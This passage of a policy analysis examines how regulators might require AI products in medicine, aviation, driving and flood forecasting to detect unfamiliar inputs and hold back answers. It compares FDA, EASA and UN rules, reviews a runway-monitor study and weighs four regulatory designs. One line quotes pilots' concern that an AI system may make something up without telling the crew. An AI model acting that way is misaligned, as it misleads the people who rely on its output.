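This comes closer to the purpose of OOD monitoring than most of the FDA's existing rules do. A maker whose product passed the uncertainty test would have shown that the product tends to hold back when it should, whether or not it contains anything called an OOD detector.

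Options for monitoring a product after release include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for drift, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. None of these would warn a patient about the answer on the screen. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. If it did, the product's ability to defer would matter more, because there would be less evidence about the product when the first patients used it.

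Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has suggested this exchange before for other devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) goes further, saying the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute. The director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the guidance could take months or years.

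### What commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, objects to the word "competency" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) because it suggests that a system has general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, to show where a system is reliable, where it isn't, and what remains uncertain. The tasks it lists include recognising when to escalate. The dispute is therefore more about the label and how broad a claim a maker may base on the tests than about whether a product should recognise its limits.

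Healthcare providers are more concerned with who is held responsible for failures. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want device makers to be responsible for safety and performance because makers are best placed to evaluate their products. That is reasonable for the finished product, but the maker may know little about the model inside it. The FDA suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially describe their training data, known failures and plans for updates, but acknowledges that they have little incentive to disclose this information.

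The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk. Under its nonbinding framework for AI agents, healthcare providers should define what an agent may do and evaluate its uncertainty, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The device industry is likely to resist a uniform requirement. In comments on an earlier FDA request, the trade group AdvaMed opposed prescriptive new monitoring requirements and argued that no single approach suits every AI device, Healthcare Dive reports.

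### Unfamiliar inputs or limits of competence

For large language models, a rule that specifically required monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs would probably fail. Developers often can't compare a question with the training data, nearly every question is new in some respect, and many dangerous errors occur on ordinary questions.

A wider duty to recognise the limits of competence fits LLMs better than a requirement for OOD monitoring. The product would have to stay within its approved use and, within that use, withhold an answer when it is unlikely to be right. An outside tester can check both without access to the training data. The duty would also suit the X-ray tool, whose maker has the training data and could use an OOD detector to help meet it.

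"Limits of competence" is so vague that a maker could satisfy it with a line telling users to see a doctor. The FDA already doubts such disclaimers and notes that adding one doesn't make a firm instruction less directive. A duty would need to be backed by measurements of how many harmful answers get through, how many sound answers the product withholds, and how both figures change on rare topics. Clinicians would have to judge the answers, because Wu's program reported no violations in the same test where a physician found five potentially harmful answers.

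## How a requirement could be written

Aviation and automated driving have gone further than medicine in setting out what a system should do at the limits of its stated domain.

### Europe's guidance on AI in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment, asks for something very close to OOD monitoring in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. A company seeking approval should design its system to check that inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. A check on range alone might accept an image of a wet runway under a low sun because each condition is within range, even if no training image combined them. The system should also check that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and the company should ensure that the results of all three checks are recorded.

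The concept paper also states that instructions and training for pilots or air traffic controllers should include procedures for handling the monitor's output, and that the system should alert them to unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA can make such guidance binding on a single project. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA wrote that it was already applying its first two AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements set for one product when existing rules don't cover it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third version of the paper that also covers systems operating with no person present.

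General rules are still some way off. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that companies would have to define each system's operational domain and show that their data represents it, and that the proposal also addresses how systems behave on data from outside that domain (*Navigating the Runway*). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation.

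Developers may struggle to comply. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, point out that EASA wants proof that the data covers the domain without critical gaps. This is hard to prove for camera images. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system may stop answering at the limits of its domain, or make something up without telling the crew.

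### What cars must do

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer and brake themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. It has been in force since January 2021, and manufacturers must meet it to get such a system approved in the countries that apply it, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The manufacturer must declare the situations in which the car will hand control back, and the car must detect them. If a motorway exit is coming up, the car must alert the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before the exit. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the car slows to a halt with its hazard lights on. The EU's 2022 rules cover fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver. They require the vehicle to detect the limits of the conditions it was designed for and to anticipate when it will leave them.

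The US does not apply the UN regulation. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, has proposed a national programme to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles, but joining would be voluntary (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*).

The driving rules concern the car's stated operating domain rather than its training data. A car on an approved road in clear weather can still misidentify an object that was not in its training data, and neither set of rules expressly requires a detector for such objects. EASA's guidance goes further because it also covers the distribution of inputs.

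### A monitor for landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues studied how three kinds of monitor perform together. They trained a model to find the runway in synthetic images from a landing aircraft, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The model made an error on 20.2% of those images.

The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. The OOD monitor measured four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. A third monitor looked for unusual features inside the model. The figures in the table are shares of all test images. The last column shows what a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

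| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Model features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

The three monitors together halved the undetected errors, but most of the reduction came from rejecting two-fifths of the images. The OOD monitor alone did barely better than chance.

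The OOD monitor did react to some unusual conditions. When the researchers added heavy fog to the images, the model's error rate rose to 29.3%, and the monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of images. But it rejected about 95% of the foggy images, and the model was correct on about 70% of those, so the monitor was detecting fog rather than the model's errors. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it missed most of the errors.

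Dario and colleagues deliberately kept the OOD monitor simple, so a better one may exist. They conclude that their monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

### What carries over to hospitals and emergency centres

An aircraft's domain can be written partly in numbers that its instruments measure. A hospital can do the same for a patient's age or the make of a scanner, but not for a disease missing from the training data.

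The fallback options differ even more. A pilot can take over the landing or go around, and a car can stop. If an X-ray tool stops, the patient still needs a diagnosis, and a call-taker can't pause an emergency call. If medicine copied the driving rule that a system must hand over or shut down at the edge of its domain, the rule would be safe only where someone competent is ready to take over.

The planning is easier to transfer. Hodge and colleagues describe a strategy, written before deployment, that specifies what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. A hospital or an emergency centre could write such a strategy for each tool, even if the tool's detector is poor.

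### Four designs

The simplest rule would require makers to install a specific type of detector, such as a Mahalanobis detector, which measures an image's distance from the training data. Inspectors could confirm that it was installed. Makers would know exactly what to build, which partly answers the worry about delay. But a maker could set the threshold so high that the detector almost never flagged anything. The choice of detector would also be arbitrary, since in the medical benchmark this type did well on unfamiliar brain scans and poorly on tissue slides. Sellers of products built on a rented language model usually couldn't install it.

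EASA has largely avoided naming techniques. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that this gives developers little guidance on turning broad objectives into requirements for a particular model. Naming a check works better when a tool's limits are explicit. For example, a rule could require every chest X-ray tool to read the patient's age and the body part from the file, and to refuse cases outside its approved use. Dario and colleagues point out that such rule-based monitors can be verified and certified.

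Regulators could instead set a performance standard and leave the method to the maker. An independent laboratory would run the product on images the maker had never seen and measure how many OOD inputs or errors it caught and how many false alarms it raised. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems, uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary number of tests in advance:

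n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the margin between the measured rate and the rate to be certified, and α is the accepted chance of certifying wrongly. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the OOD films in a test. To certify with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, the laboratory needs 600 OOD films. It would need another 600 for each further kind of OOD input, and there may not be 600 films of a very rare disease. The paper's example is a failure rate of one in a billion, certified with 99% confidence. If the margin is also one in a billion, the formula gives more than two billion billion tests.

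A maker could game a performance standard by training its detector on the kinds of input it expects in the test, so the laboratory would have to keep changing the test inputs. A standard that demanded only a 20% cut in undetected errors would be even easier to meet, because a product could comply by rejecting a fifth of all cases at random. A standard that counts errors caught and also limits the correct answers rejected would answer Guérin's objection that unfamiliarity is the wrong target, and much of the objection about alerts. It would not help with inputs that nobody thought to test, and small makers would find the testing expensive.

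A third design would require monitoring by default but let a maker explain in its safety file why its product doesn't need it. The file would list the OOD inputs the maker can foresee, what the product does with each, and who would catch any resulting error. A silent trial in which a detector found no more errors than simple rules based on patient age and scanner would be a good justification. Regulators would check compliance by reviewing the argument and its evidence.

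EASA takes a similar approach to the AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Makers of medical tools would be tempted to paste the same sentence about a qualified doctor into every file. A regulator could therefore demand evidence that doctors catch the relevant errors, and could specify events that would void each justification, such as a hospital repeatedly using an adult tool on children. This design addresses the industry's complaint that no single approach suits every device, and it can accommodate language models. It depends heavily on regulators having enough skilled staff to reject weak arguments.

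The lightest requirement would be for the maker to disclose whether its product checks each input, what the check compares the input with, what happens after a flag, and how the check performed on each kind of OOD input. An auditor could rerun the tests to verify the maker's claims. Makers would probably prefer to report whatever looks best, such as results on images of the wrong organ or the more favorable meaning of FPR@95, so regulators would need to prescribe the form of the disclosure. Disclosure would be inexpensive and would not delay products. It would also help the voluntary market that Coleman wants for his Digital Similarity Analysis, because hospitals could see which products lack a check. But it would not protect a patient whose doctor never reads it.

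### Three cases

The designs would work differently for a pharmacy that uses AI to screen retinal photographs with no doctor reviewing the results, a radiologist who uses AI as an aid while reading every chest film, and a county that uses an AI flood forecast to decide on evacuations.

| Design | Retinal screening | X-ray aid | Flood forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named technique | Useful for blurred photographs and patients outside the approved ages | Useful for age and body part | Useful for checking whether forecast rain exceeds the training record |
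| Performance standard | Workable, because laboratories can collect photographs of other eye diseases | Workable for children and new scanners, less so for rare diseases | Hard to test, because record floods are too rare |
| Justification for having no monitor | Hard to make, because nobody else would catch the error | Possible if the radiologist reads the film before seeing the AI's answer | Possible if the agency also runs an independent forecast |
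| Disclosure | Too weak alone, because patients can't judge the risk | Helps the hospital choose and set up a tool | Helps forecasters see when a river is beyond the levels in the training data |

Whether to withhold a flagged answer depends on the fallback. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong on a flagged case, e the chance that the fallback is wrong, H the harm from a wrong answer, and C the cost of using the fallback, including any delay. Withholding the answer is worthwhile if

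(p − e) × H > C

In the pharmacy, the fallback is an appointment with an eye specialist. Suppose the specialist is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong result does as much harm as 40 needless appointments. The product should withhold its answer whenever the chance of an error exceeds 7.5%. If specialists are so scarce that each appointment does ten times as much harm, because other patients wait longer, the threshold rises to 30%.

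This is the strongest of the three cases for a performance standard. The tool acts alone, so a missed disease may go unnoticed until the next screening. Most patients can also wait a few days for a second opinion. When monitoring flags an input, the product should withhold its answer rather than add a warning, because nobody present can evaluate the warning.

A justification for having no monitor on the X-ray aid could be convincing if the radiologist records a finding before the tool shows its answer, because the human reading is then a real check. If the tool's marks appear first, automation bias makes the reading less independent. If the hospital lets the tool decide which films the radiologist reads first, the tool acts on its own for a while, and a patient with a collapsed lung could wait for hours at the bottom of the list. A sensible rule would require the software to leave flagged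 films in their normal place in the queue or move them up.

For the X-ray aid, requiring the maker to justify the lack of a monitor is therefore better than a uniform standard, provided the justification covers a particular way of using the tool. The maker should also disclose to the hospital which way of using it was assumed.

In the flood case, as with hurricanes, withholding the AI forecast would usually be a mistake, because the monitor would flag the forecasts the county most needs. If a hydrological model is also unreliable at extreme river levels, p and e may be close, and hiding the AI forecast would gain nothing. The forecaster should see both forecasts, with a note that the predicted river level is higher than any in the AI's training data.

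On a large river, forecasters have a day or more to compare models and check upstream gauges. In a steep valley they may have less than an hour, so the agency should decide beforehand how to respond to a flag, for example by evacuating at a lower predicted water level than usual. A county with no second model and no gauges would have to rely on such a plan even on a slow river. For flood forecasting, the most valuable duty is the agency's rather than the maker's: to maintain an independent forecast and a plan for when it disagrees with the AI model's.

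### Who sets the threshold and who gets the flags

The formula could also be used to divide the work according to who can estimate each term. The maker can estimate p from its tests, but it can't choose the best threshold for every site because it doesn't know how good the local specialists are or how long their queue is. The hospital or agency knows more about e and C but seldom has enough OOD cases to estimate p.

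The maker should build the monitor, test it at several thresholds, and publish the detection and false alarm rates for each. The hospital would choose among those thresholds after running the tool silently on its own films. For a product that acts alone, the regulator should set a minimum detection rate, so that a clinic can't lower the monitor's sensitivity just to save on referrals. A small hospital without technical staff could keep the maker's default setting, but the maker should then have to check the false alarm rate there.

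The flag should go to whoever can act on it. For the pharmacy screening, that is the eye clinic, which also needs the photograph and the reason for the referral. The patient needs only a clear message that the screening gave no result. For the X-ray aid, the radiologist should see a flag on an urgent film, but repeated flags from a new scanner should go to the person responsible for the tool. Flags on flood forecasts should go to the duty forecaster, who can turn them into advice. If the agency sent raw flags to the public, some people might take "outside the training data" to mean they could ignore the forecast.

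Monitoring records should go to more than one place. EASA gives separate monitoring duties to the organisation that uses a system and the company that sought its approval. The user checks that daily operations are safe, and the company looks for input changes that its original assumptions don't cover. EASA also wants enough data for investigators to reconstruct an accident. In medicine, the hospital would review individual flags and decide when to stop using a tool, while the maker would combine flags from many hospitals and repair the product. The law would have to require hospitals to share those records while protecting patients' privacy, because the maker can't otherwise learn, for example, that its tool keeps receiving children's X-rays.

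An emergency agency needs a somewhat different duty from a hospital's. A hospital normally buys a finished device from a maker that a regulator supervises. A flood agency may build its own model, adapt a public one or take forecasts from a national weather service, and often no regulator approves the product first. If the agency built the model, it should have the maker's duties as well. If it buys forecasts, it could write the monitoring and disclosure terms into the contract. Small counties have little bargaining power, so a state or national government would have to negotiate those terms for them.
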